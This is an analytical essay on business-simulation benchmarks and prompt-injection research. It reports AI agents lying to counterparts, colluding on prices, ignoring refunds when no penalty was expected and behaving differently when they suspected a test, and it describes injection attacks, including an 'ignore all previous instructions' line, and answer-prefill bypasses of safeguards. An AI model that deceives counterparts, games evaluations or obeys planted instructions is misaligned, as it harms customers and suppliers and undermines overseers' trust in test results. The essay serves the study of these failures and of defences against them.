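There is little direct evidence on this, because the table gives scam losses for only two models, and only as a ratio between them. GPT-6 Astra probably couldn't have earned $15,515 while losing large sums to fraud, but its profit doesn't measure how many fraudulent offers it accepted. To show that a model can be both honest and hard to cheat, Andon Labs would need to publish scam losses for the models that didn't lie.

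### Did Anthropic bring the business training back?

Opus 5 earned about as much as Opus 4.7 and also invented quotes, as you would expect if Anthropic had restored the training it removed from Opus 4.8. The summary of the Opus 5 system card does not indicate whether Anthropic did so. The card's general description of the training covers data sources, fine-tuning and Claude's constitution, but not business skills.

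Greater ability could explain the profits just as well. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 "across the board", with some of the largest gains in long office tasks. An agent that keeps its machine stocked and remembers its suppliers would earn more without any special training in business. Ability doesn't explain the lying as easily, since GPT-6 Astra was more successful and didn't lie. But Anthropic could have reintroduced dishonesty through another training environment that rewarded it, without restoring the old one.

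Restored training alone also doesn't easily explain Opus 5.5, which lied like Opus 4.7 but refused to collude. If Anthropic did bring the old training back, it probably changed something else as well. Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but that gap is smaller than the ± figure of $2,094 for Opus 5, so it isn't good evidence that giving up cartels lowered earnings.

### Is it only a game?

All these results come from a simulation in which nobody loses real money, and there are several reasons to doubt that they show how a model would behave in a real business.

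One is the prompt. BusinessDay reports that Opus 4.6 was instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In the prompt on Andon Labs' page for the benchmark, the agent is told that it will be "judged solely" on that balance. A model that lies under such instructions may just be doing what it thinks its operator wants.

But GPT-5.5 played in the same games as Opus 4.7 and still paid refunds, so the prompt doesn't force a model to cheat. A manager who tells a new employee to do whatever it takes doesn't normally mean fraud, and a shop owner might well write a similar prompt without thinking about it. In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to be honest with counterparts.

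The prompt still limits what these tests can show about ordinary use. A tester could measure the prompt's effect by running the same model with an added line that forbids false statements and price agreements. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a clear instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested, according to TechRepublic. If one line also stopped the lying in Vending-Bench without increasing scam losses, the shop owner could get much of the benefit of a model like Opus 4.7 with few drawbacks.

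Another objection is that ruthless play in a game is acceptable. One commenter on the GPT-5.5 result argued that an honest model should be free to be good at Diplomacy, a board game in which players routinely lie to each other, as long as it can tell games from reality. Another replied that people who play such games have all agreed to the deception, whereas nobody told the Vending-Bench agents that lying was part of the game. The reply seems right given how Andon Labs presents the simulation, in which a company has hired an agent to run a vending machine.

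The argument for ruthless play is stronger when a model correctly identifies its setting as a simulation, and many do. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that lies only to simulated suppliers harms nobody, but it has to be right about which suppliers are simulated. A real supplier's email can look much like a test, particularly to a model that has seen many tests in training.

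This is presumably one reason why Anthropic's constitution says it wants Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, a passage cheema quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). By Anthropic's own measure, Claude models do not yet do this. Investigators examined the models' internal activations and found strong signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, or in which direction.

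A model that suspects it is being tested could lie more or less than it otherwise would. It may lie more freely if it thinks nobody is real, or behave better than it would in a real shop if it thinks the testers are looking for lies. This suspicion may also affect how easily it falls for scams, since an agent that thinks its $9,000 isn't real has less reason to protect it.

Claude Fable 5.2 shows how a model's awareness of being tested can distort a test of its resistance to cheats. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model recalled details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that the parties it dealt with were fake. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customer complaints for test questions. It was still a poor buyer, placing orders too small to earn wholesale prices and haggling weakly. If such a model lost little money to scams,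 the reason could be its memory of the benchmark or its small orders, more than any skill at judging suppliers.

Opus 4.8's improved conduct is somewhat in doubt because awareness may have affected it. Andon Labs found that when the model declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so more from fear of bad consequences than from ethics. It once decided not to collude because this was "risky and probably against the rules". At other times it reasoned about what punishments the simulation might contain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had turned down collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more" than short-term gains.

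A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acts, so this difference may mean less than it appears to. But if Opus 4.8 did abstain out of fear, it might behave worse where it expects no punishment. Opus 5 reasoned this way in one run, when it decided to ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty, as TechRepublic recounts. The simulated management sent the same automated reply to every complaint, saying it might or might not act on it.

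A real supplier can stop delivering to a customer that lies, and a real buyer who doesn't get a refund can dispute the charge with the bank. The simulation may therefore make dishonesty look more profitable than it is, and training in a similar environment could teach a model to expect the same elsewhere. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* avoids this problem by having models start real businesses and compete for real profit. Profits so far are small or negative. One business, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177. But the customers are real, so a record of what the models tell them would be better evidence of how an agent treats people outside a game.

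## How to find out whether the training change is the cause

Claude Opus 4.8 was easier to cheat than Opus 4.7 and, in some settings, easier to hijack. Comparing the two releases can't show whether the training that Anthropic removed between them was the cause, though it is the obvious candidate, because releases differ in many ways at once. Testing this requires an ablation, an experiment in which a developer trains the same model with and without one part of the training.

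Anthropic has not published an ablation of the training it removed. Researchers have run related experiments on other models, and the results are mixed.

### What else changes between two releases

A new release usually comes with new data, environments and graders. Anthropic has said that it left the business training out of Opus 4.8, but it has not said what it added. If it added computer-use tasks in which every page was safe to act on, those tasks could have made the model easier to hijack in computer use, even if leaving out the business training had no effect there.

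The two versions may also reason by different amounts because their default effort settings differ. Using the same setting for both helps but isn't enough. In the vending-machine business, Opus 4.8 reasoned far more than Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. It therefore makes sense to record how much each version reasons, and to compare them at similar amounts of reasoning as well as at the same setting.

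The attacks may suit one version better, as the browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7 probably did. Safeguards may also work better on one version than on another, so a gap measured with safeguards on could come from them.

A change in an agent's skill can look like a change in its resistance to hijacking, because a more skilled agent reaches more of the planted instructions and succeeds at more of those it tries to follow.

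Finally, training randomizes the order of the examples, and in reinforcement learning the attempts that a model learns from are also random. So two runs of the same recipe produce somewhat different models, and a comparison of two releases has only one run of each.

Comparing more models doesn't solve these problems. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 injection attacks against 19 models, found that greater capability doesn't by itself make a model robust. It treats the other associations it found, such as between attack success and run length, as reasons to do controlled experiments. Dziemian and colleagues concluded from 13 models that model family and training method matter more than raw capability. That is a good reason to suspect training, but it doesn't show which part of it is responsible.

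### Removing one ingredient and nothing else

An ablation starts from one copy of the model saved just before the training in question. The developer trains one version with the full recipe and another with the suspected part removed, keeping everything else the same, including the reasoning settings and the software around the model.

If business environments make up a tenth of training, a version without them either trains for less time or spends more time on everything else, and either change could affect the results. A third version, with the same amount of unrelated training removed instead, would show how large that effect is.

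Anthropic described the removed training as covering business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. These parts may have had different effects, which can't be separated by removing both together. The best experiment would therefore train four versions of the model: one with both parts, one with only the business part, one with only the adversarial part, and one with neither. Testing the versions with only one part would show whether the business part caused the lying and the adversarial part caused the resistance to scams.

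The developer should repeat each version several times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. Testing one trained model more thoroughly is no substitute. Let σ be the standard deviation of the attack success rate between training runs, and τ the error from testing each model on a limited number of attempts. With s runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

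√(2(σ² + τ²) / s).

Suppose σ is 3 percentage points and the tester makes 2,000 independent attempts on each model, of which about 7% succeed. Then τ is about 0.6 points. With one run of each version, the standard error is 4.3 points, and unlimited attempts would only reduce it to 4.2. Five runs of each version would reduce it to 1.9.

A simple test also shows that at least four runs of each version are needed to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Suppose every run without the ingredient is easier to hijack than every run with it. With three runs of each version, the six results can be divided into two groups of three in C(6,3) = 20 ways, so chance would produce a separation this clean, in either direction, with probability 2/20 = 0.10. With four runs of each, the probability is 2/70, or about 0.03.

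Evaluators then test every trained model against the same fixed attacks and against new ones that attackers develop against the versions with and without the ingredient. Adapting attacks to every training run would take a lot of work, so a reasonable compromise is to adapt them to one run of each version and replay them on the other runs.

The tester should measure scam losses, honesty, false alarms and ordinary task skill on the same models. If the version without the business training loses more to scams, lies less and does office work equally well, removing that training explains both the improved honesty and the extra scam losses. If it also does office work worse, the extra losses may come from a general loss of ability. If its scam losses don't change, something else that changed between the releases is the cause.

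Only the developer can run this experiment on a closed model, since nobody else has the saved copy or the environments. Training eight or more versions of a leading model would be expensive, so the developer could use a smaller model or a shortened recipe, although the effect might differ at full scale.

### Harmless training and harmful requests

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hahm, Min and colleagues show how training for skill can weaken safety. In a controlled experiment, they fine-tuned three small open models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding, and tested the models before and after. The table shows the web results, in percent. The harmful tasks come from WebDojo, a set of simulated websites that the researchers built.

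| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.42 → 22.42 | 32.88 → 64.38 | 26.03 → 6.85 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 5.45 → 16.97 | 20.55 → 54.79 | 4.11 → 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.03 → 7.27 | 49.32 → 60.27 | 2.74 → 10.96 |

The paper's introduction reports that Llama's task success rose by 20.0 percentage points and its attack success by 38.09 points. The 38.09 figure seems to be left over from the version Hahm and colleagues released in 2025, in which Llama's attack success rose from 23.81% to 61.90% on 63 harmful tasks. The table in the 2026 version gives a rise of 31.5 points, which is the better figure to cite.

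The two versions of the paper differ more on Qwen. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen completed 14.29% of the harmful tasks in the 2025 version and 49.32% in the 2026 version. The model was the same, so the test presumably changed. As a result, the rise after fine-tuning shrank from 42.9 percentage points to 11.0.

The "attacks" in WebDojo are harmful requests from the user, such as to buy cocaine from an online shop or post abuse, not instructions planted in a web page. The experiment therefore measures how readily an agent obeys such requests, and it is not evidence about prompt injection.

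Its results also depend on the agent's skill. An agent that can't use a shopping site will fail to buy cocaine there even if it doesn't refuse. After fine-tuning, GLM and Qwen completed more harmful tasks, although GLM refused exactly as often as before and Qwen refused more often. They had probably just become better at using websites. Llama's refusals, by contrast, fell by 19 points.

Greater skill is a less likely explanation for Llama's coding results. Fine-tuning left its success rate on harmless coding tasks unchanged at 71.77%, but the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 43.38% to 66.06%, and its refusal rate fell from 15.17% to 2.60%. Greater skill remains possible because the harmless tasks simulated household chores, while the harmful ones involved system files and networks. Two closed models fine-tuned on the same kind of coding data, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash,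 also completed more harmful tasks.

Earlier work found something similar in ordinary chat. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model on widely used instruction datasets and found that both became less safe. The models were consistently more vulnerable in some categories of request, including fraud. But a model may help its user commit fraud without being easy to defraud itself.

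Harmless examples may have this effect by making models more inclined to comply. *DataShield* (2026) found this shift when it compared models' internal activations before and after harmless fine-tuning, although the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Hahm and colleagues found that pushing the fine-tuned Llama's activations in a direction associated with harmful requests raised its refusal rate on WebDojo from 0% to 95.9%, so the fine-tuning evidently hadn't erased its ability to refuse.

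### Changing the first words of a reply

Hahm and colleagues' remedy relies on that surviving ability. Before fine-tuning, every refusal Llama gave on WebDojo began with "I cannot". Afterwards, its replies usually began with an action. When the researchers started each reply with "I can't", the model refused every harmful web task. But it also refused some harmless tasks, and its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3% on the web and from 84.3% to 46.8% in coding.

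Their method, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for an opening that does less damage. (The "injection" here is the developer's own text, not an attack.) In each of 20 rounds, a language model proposes five openings. A program scores each one by adding the rate at which the agent refuses harmful tasks to the rate at which it still attempts harmless ones. The best openings guide the next round's proposals, and the method selects the one with the highest total. One opening it selected stated that the assistant helps with constructive tasks and refuses harmful ones.

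PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 66.2 points on web tasks and 44.6 on coding tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points. Some agents still refused too few harmful tasks. The Llama coding agent refused 35.6% with PING, and 39.1% when the researchers added WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests. Adding WildGuard raised the Gemini agent's refusals from 69.5% to 80.8%.

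Optimised text made the model refuse 79.4% of harmful web tasks when placed at the start of its reply, but only 14.3% when placed at the end of the user's request. This fits the idea that fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model begins its answers.

These results concern harmful user requests, so they don't show whether PING would help against prompt injection. In an injection, the user's request is usually harmless and the agent should carry it out. The opening would have to make the agent refuse one later step without abandoning the task.

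### Fine-tuned agents that were harder to hijack

Zhan and colleagues tested actual injections and found the opposite pattern. The gap between prompted and fine-tuned agents grew when the injections included a line telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions. With that line, attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against the prompted GPT-4 agent and 7.1% of the time against the fine-tuned one. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 39.8% and 8.4%.

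This comparison was not an ablation, because OpenAI may have changed other things in the fine-tuned agents besides training them to call tools. The prompted agents wrote their thoughts and tool calls as ordinary text, in a format called ReAct, while the fine-tuned ones used OpenAI's built-in format for tool calls. Its clearer separation between messages and tool results might explain part of the gap. The prompt told the ReAct agents to avoid harmful tool calls, so a missing warning doesn't explain why they were more vulnerable. The attacks were also fixed, and the researchers left out replies that didn't follow the required format.

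Even if fine-tuning did cause the improvement, the two results are compatible, because the same training could make an agent more obedient to its user and less likely to obey anyone else. Demonstrations of completed tasks teach an agent to do what its user asks. An agent that learns this too well will buy cocaine if its user asks, but it may also ignore a stranger's request to forward the user's email, because that isn't part of the task.

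This explanation doesn't fit Opus 4.8, which was more likely than Opus 4.7 to carry out harmful computer-use tasks for its user and also easier to hijack in computer use. But if the explanation is right, training on demonstrations in which an agent obeys instructions it finds in documents should make injections more likely to succeed.

### Learning to obey documents

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*. They used OpenClaw, a personal agent that can learn from its user's feedback. In the learning phase, a simulated user asked the agent to read a file or message and "complete the task described in it", then praised the agent when it succeeded. In the test phase, the user asked only for the contents or a summary of a new file, in which a third party had planted a similar task. A program checked whether the agent had carried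 out the planted task, for example by looking for a file that the task told the agent to create.

Some agents learned through reinforcement learning, which updated part of the model's weights. Others kept the weights fixed, while a second model turned past conversations into written lessons, or skills, for later prompts. The first method is closer to a developer's training change. The table gives the average attack success rate per attempt, in percent, on new content across five tasks.

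| Model | Reinforcement learning | Written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.2 → 18.5 | 1.3 → 19.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2 → 46.5 | 4.7 → 53.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 11.0 → 38.5 |
| Inkling-Small | 3.0 → 6.0 | 2.2 → 16.2 |

The averages don't show how much the effect varied between tasks. GPT-OSS-120B obeyed 13.3% of planted instructions to create a file in an online drive before reinforcement learning and 95.0% after, but it never obeyed an instruction to add someone to a chat channel at either point. The small rise for Inkling-Small came almost entirely from one task. A tester who had chosen a different task could have concluded that the training was harmless.

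A test of ordinary task performance would also have missed the problem. With written skills, GPT-OSS-20B delivered the summary its user wanted in 97.5% of email conversations, up from 44.2%. In 62.5% of them, it also added a colleague to a channel without the user's permission.

The researchers then varied the feedback to find out which part caused the damage. They used Qwen3.8-27B with written skills on a single task, which was to create a file.

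| What the agent learned from | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No learning | 0.0 |
| Praise for doing the task in the file | 35.8 |
| Criticism for doing it | 0.0 |
| Praise for reading files that contain no task | 0.0 |
| Praise for doing the task, plus praise for reading files that contain no task | 35.0 |
| Praise for doing the task when asked, plus praise for leaving it alone when not asked | 5.8 |

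The comparison shows that the agent had learned to carry out tasks it finds in files even if the user hasn't asked for them, a mistake Wang and colleagues call authorization conflation. One of the written skills told it to carry out each embedded instruction exactly once and did not mention the user's permission. Only examples of leaving such tasks alone, not more practice at ordinary reading, taught the agent that the user has to ask first. Learning from praise was not enough to cause the problem, since praise for reading files with no task had no effect.

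Most of the planted tasks were harmless, but the habit of following them carried over to more harmful ones. The researchers gave Qwen seven such skills and tested it on 27 harmful instructions that hadn't appeared during learning, including some to delete files. Qwen obeyed in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with one of 162 without the skills. The researchers had selected these instructions in an initial screening, so 73% probably overstates how often a typical harmful instruction would work.

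This is strong evidence that a training change can cause prompt injections to succeed. But the researchers added training that rewarded something very close to the failure they later tested, while Anthropic removed training whose content it hasn't described. A change less closely related to the failure being tested might have a smaller effect, or none.

The results also show why several training runs are necessary. With written skills on the file-creation task, Qwen ended at 0% in the main experiment, 35.8% in the experiment on feedback and 77.5% in a run that tracked its progress. Some of this spread may come from differences in set-up. In the main experiment, though, the second model happened to write skills that told the agent to check where an instruction came from. The agent then resisted every attack, so a developer who had tried only that run would have found no danger.

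If the shop owner's agent learns from feedback, it can become easier to hijack without any new release. A security test from the day the owner installed it is weak evidence of how it will behave after months of praise for following instructions in suppliers' emails. In two agents that learn from feedback, the attack success rate rose from zero before learning to 95.0% and 97.5% afterward. Marking tool outputs as untrusted reduced those rates to 37.5% and 47.5%.

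### Better summaries and more hijacking

One way to stop a model from obeying an attacker is never to teach it to follow instructions. JATMO ("Jack of All Trades, Master of One") takes a model that has only learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on a single task. In *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, Suri and McCrae (2025) trained three such models to summarise product reviews. They compared them with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could already follow instructions before they fine-tuned it on the same data. The attacks tried to make a model add the word "pwned" to its summary or reveal the date.

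| Model | Summary quality (ROUGE-L) | Attack success rate per prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.29 | 9.68 |
| LLaMA 2-7B | 0.33 | 11.11 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.43 | 25.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 100.00 |

Models that summarised better were easier to hijack. Suri and McCrae suggest that models better at following instructions are also better at following malicious ones. If so, any training that improves an agent's work might also make the agent easier to hijack.

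Four models are too few to establish a link between quality and vulnerability. If the two were unrelated, the four models would still rank in the same order on both one time in 24. GPT-3.5 Turbo also differs from the others in size and earlier training, and its quality score is probably inflated because ROUGE-L measures overlap with reference summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo, the other three models' rankings would match by chance one time in six.

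The study has better evidence that models without instruction training were much harder to hijack, though not immune. That doesn't help a purchasing agent, which has to follow many kinds of instructions. A link between quality and vulnerability is also hard to reconcile with the fine-tuned GPT-4 agent in Zhan and colleagues' test, or with later Claude models that are both more capable than Opus 4.8 and harder to hijack in coding. Vulnerability seems to depend more on what a model learns to obey than on how well it works.

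### Removing safety data or dangerous material

No published experiment seems to have removed general safety data, or the training that teaches a model which instructions take priority, from an otherwise unchanged recipe and then measured prompt injection. Tests of defensive training come closest, since they compare a model before and after the developer adds examples of attacks. But a recipe contains much more safety training than those examples, and removing the rest could have a different effect. Hahm and colleagues produced models that refused less and would have suited such a test, but the attacks they reported on were harmful user requests rather than prompt injections.

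There is also no public result on how filtering out dangerous material affects a model's susceptibility to prompt injection or manipulation by counterparts. The obvious case to check is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights. The company says it reduced the model's hacking skills.

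Outside testers have examined the model's safeguards, but only against harmful users. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer. PING also writes the opening of the answer, but does so to make the model refuse harmful requests.

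If Moonshot has versions of the model with and without the removed material, it could run most of the ablation by giving both the same injections and fraudulent offers. But a model that knows less about hacking may attempt an injected hacking task and fail, which would make it look more resistant than it is. Injected tasks that both versions can easily do, such as creating a file or forwarding an email, would avoid this problem.

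## How to train resistance back in, and what to retest

A developer who wants the honesty of Opus 4.8 and the resistance of Opus 4.7 doesn't have to restore the old training. Several methods from 2026 teach a model to resist prompt injection, most with little loss of performance on ordinary work. The studies of these methods are much less help with scams, because none measured how much money an agent loses to dishonest counterparts before or after training.

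### An attacker that trains alongside its targets

GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), it learns by self-play, training at the same time as the models it targets. GPT-Red controls part of what the target reads, such as an email, a web page banner or a tool's output. It earns a reward when its attack works, and the target earns one when it resists and finishes the user's task. As the targets improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. OpenAI used as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs, then used the finished attacker to write injections for training GPT-5.6.

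OpenAI doesn't give its reward formula, but Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, give one for a small public system of the same kind. They trained two copies of the open model Qwen3-8B, one as attacker and one as defender. For each run, a judge model gives the defender +1 or −1 for safety, and +1 or −1 for completing the legitimate part of the task:

R(defender) = safety + task completion

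R(attacker) = −(average of R(defender) over several runs of the same task)

A defender scores 2 if it ignores the injection and finishes the job, and 0 if it safely refuses the whole job, so it can't get the best score by refusing everything.

This training cut the attack success rate per case in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces from 22.2% to 6.2%. Training against a fixed attacker cut it almost as much, to 6.7%. Letting the attacker learn helped more on a benchmark of attacks on an agent's tools, where it lowered the rate from 38.6% to 32.9%. The model kept its ordinary skills, with accuracy in calling functions staying at 66% and accuracy on questions that need several tools in sequence rising from 21.8% to 48.0%. But the fully trained attacker still beat the fully trained defender 49.8% of the time, compared with 92.6% against the original model.

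OpenAI reports a far lower rate, with GPT-Red's direct injections succeeding on only 0.05% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test in held-out environments, but GPT-Red also generated the model's training examples, so the result is weak evidence about other attackers. The success rate also depends on which attacks are tested. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that use fake reasoning, which worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI says only that they work less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

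OpenAI also reports that, on its hardest benchmark for direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI does not give either failure rate or name the earlier model, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5.

The evidence is less clear for injections that arrive through tools, which are the greater worry for agents. GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 97% on several such benchmarks, covering developer tools and browsing, but OpenAI gives no earlier scores for comparison, so these results could even be a decline. OpenAI's score for attacks on connectors had already fallen between GPT-5.4-thinking and GPT-5.5, even though it had been training every new model against GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.3. Training against a strong attacker evidently doesn't guarantee progress on every attack surface. Anyone moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6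 would want to compare their connector scores.

OpenAI credits GPT-Red for the improvement, and developers rarely tie a change in robustness to particular training. But it hasn't published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so some of the gain may come from other changes. It also says that ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that it checked for excessive refusals, but it gives no figures for either.

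### Learning from the model's own safe runs

Training against injections can make an agent reluctant to act on anything its tools return. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to change a password. When a tool returns a verification code, the original model uses it to finish the job. After an earlier kind of defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code, even though it was told to complete the task alone.

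RAISED tries to avoid this by using the original model as the teacher:

1. The model invents small tasks, each with tools, a user's request and a program that checks the result. In many of them, the agent has to follow legitimate guidance from a tool, and some of that guidance is worded like an injection.
2. The model attempts the tasks, and the researchers keep 10,000 runs that pass the check.
3. The model writes injections for the tool outputs in those runs, without seeing the user's request.
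4. A trainable copy reads the runs, about half of them with injections added. It learns to predict what the original model predicted when there was no injection.

The fourth step minimises a measure of disagreement, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, at each token (a word or part of one):

D = Σ q(v) × ln(q(v) / p(v))

Here q(v) is the probability that the original model gives to token v on the clean text, and p(v) is the probability that the copy gives to it on the text that may contain an injection. Suppose there are only two options, and the original gives a 90% probability to continuing the user's task. If the injection lowers the copy's probability of continuing to 40%, the disagreement is 0.55. If the copy's probability is 85%, the disagreement is about 0.01. Training the copy to reduce this disagreement teaches it to carry on as if the injection weren't there.

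The results are good, and three training runs per model make them more reliable than most. On the open model Gemma-4-12B, RAISED cut AgentDojo's attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by one percentage point. SecAlign++, the method behind Meta-SecAlign, resisted attacks about as well but lowered that share from 84.5% to 77.3%.

More defensive training isn't always better. On another open model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, doubling the length of SecAlign++ training cut the attack success rate from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the score on short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. A developer who measured only the attack success rate would have chosen the longer training.

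RAISED has two important limits. The attacks were fixed, and Dhouib and colleagues don't claim robustness to adaptive ones. They tried an automated attacker, but against most of the models it never earned the reward it needed to learn, so they rightly don't count its failure as evidence of safety. The copy also inherits the original model's mistakes. If Anthropic applied the method to Opus 4.8, the model would probably keep both its honesty and its willingness to pay for a worthless membership.

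### Learning from mistakes

RAISED teaches a model to carry on as if there were no injection, whereas *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) teaches it to notice the injection and explain why obeying would be wrong. The researchers inserted injections into correct runs and had the model propose three actions at each step, some of which followed the injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also saw the correct action, then wrote a short reflection that stated the user's goal, identified the injection, and explained why the correct action was better than the model's mistakes. They then trained the model to write such a reflection before acting.

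The table shows both methods on AgentDojo, in percent. Attack success is per case, and ordinary tasks contain no attack.

| Method | Model | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISED | Gemma-4-12B | 39.5 → 1.0 | 84.5 → 83.5 |
| RAISED | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 11.7 → 0.5 | 48.5 → 50.2 |
| RAISED | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.8 → 0.9 | 88.7 → 87.3 |
| Self-reflection | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.59 → 1.26 | 27.84 → 37.11 |
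| Self-reflection | Qwen3-4B | 10.85 → 0.84 | 57.73 → 50.52 |
| Self-reflection | Qwen3-8B | 16.97 → 1.05 | 60.82 → 51.55 |

You can't use the table to rank the methods, because they started from different models and the set-ups differ. Even the same model, Qwen3-8B, starts at 16.97% here and at 22.2% in *AgentSafeEvo*.

Self-reflection seems to have made Llama better at ordinary tasks and the Qwen models worse. But Llama's gain and Qwen3-8B's loss each come to nine tasks out of only 97, so either could be chance.

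An adaptive attacker did much better than the fixed attacks. The researchers trained a separate attacker against each model and tested it on 100 cases from InjecAgent. By the end, it succeeded in 17.0% of cases against the self-reflecting Qwen3-8B and 59.5% against the original. It succeeded in 17.5% of cases against the self-reflecting Llama, 98.5% against the original Llama, and 69.5% against Meta-SecAlign, which starts from the same Llama model. The new training helped, but a developer who saw only the 1% in the table would badly underestimate the remaining risk.

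The protection also depends on the model reasoning before it acts. Turning reasoning off raised Qwen3-8B's AgentDojo rate from 1.05% to 14.33%. A shop owner who turned it off to save money would lose most of the benefit.

The most useful result is an ablation showing that examples of good behaviour weren't enough, and that the model also needed to learn what was wrong with the alternatives. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the same correct actions without any reflections, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 60.0% of cases, about as often as against the untrained model. When they kept the parts of the reflection that identified the goal and the injection but removed the comparison with the model's own mistakes, the attacker succeeded in 65.0%.

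### How far resistance carries over

A purchasing agent reads emails through one tool, price lists through another, and perhaps messages from other companies' agents. Training it to resist attacks in one of these may not protect it from attacks in the others.

*TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) tested this by changing only how an attack arrived. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, first solved a school maths problem. It then received text that pushed a wrong answer, as a follow-up in the conversation, a retrieved document, a tool output or a message from another agent. An attack succeeded if the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

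In training, the model earned rewards for a correct final answer, valid steps, keeping the sound parts of its earlier reasoning, and changing its mind only when the new evidence was valid. It lost reward for rambling. A further penalty applied when it drifted from its original reasoning in response to false evidence. With retrieved documents, rewarding only the correct answer cut the attack success rate from 65.5% to 21.3%. Using the full set of rewards lowered it to 13.8%, and adding the drift penalty lowered it to 6.1%.

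The next table shows how well each kind of training carried over, as attack success rates in percent.

| Trained on | Follow-ups | Documents | Tool outputs | Agent messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 65.5 | 59.4 | 46.5 |
| Documents | 14.5 | 6.1 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| Tool outputs | 20.0 | 20.2 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| Agent messages | 19.6 | 15.7 | 26.3 | 18.4 |
| Documents and tool outputs | 11.3 | 5.2 | 21.7 | 17.5 |

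Every kind of training made the model more resistant in every channel, but unevenly. Training on documents protected the model very well against attacks in documents, but left it about four times as vulnerable to those in tool outputs and agent messages as to those in documents. Training on tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks in tool outputs from 59.4% to 15.0% and protected the other channels almost as well.

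Oddly, training on agent messages worked best against attacks in documents, but this may be chance. Each rate comes from roughly 160 problems, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about four points, and 15.7% and 18.4% are less than three points apart. After one fewer pass through the training data, the same model was most resistant to follow-ups, at 12.4%, with documents at 21.8%. The gap between 6.1% and 25.7% after document training is much too large to attribute to chance.

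The document-trained model still used outside text rather than simply rejecting it. Given only a document's useful evidence, it was right 83.0% of the time. Adding an attack to the document changed 13.8% of its correct answers, compared with 58.1% for the untrained model. But the attack success rate on documents rose from 6.1% to 23.8% when attacks targeted the defence.

Mishra and colleagues used maths problems and didn't test ordinary tool use, so their results may not apply to an agent that can spend money. The tool-output training didn't reduce maths accuracy, which rose from 64.0% to 77.5% when there was no attack. The uneven transfer is still a good reason to test every channel, particularly as the resistance of released models also varies between surfaces. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that computer-use attacks on the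 same model often worked.

### What later Claude models measured

Anthropic's newer models have recovered much of the resistance that Opus 4.8 lost. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI to build a replacement for the saturated Agent Red Teaming benchmark. The new benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios across tool use, coding and computer use, according to TechFeed. The attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

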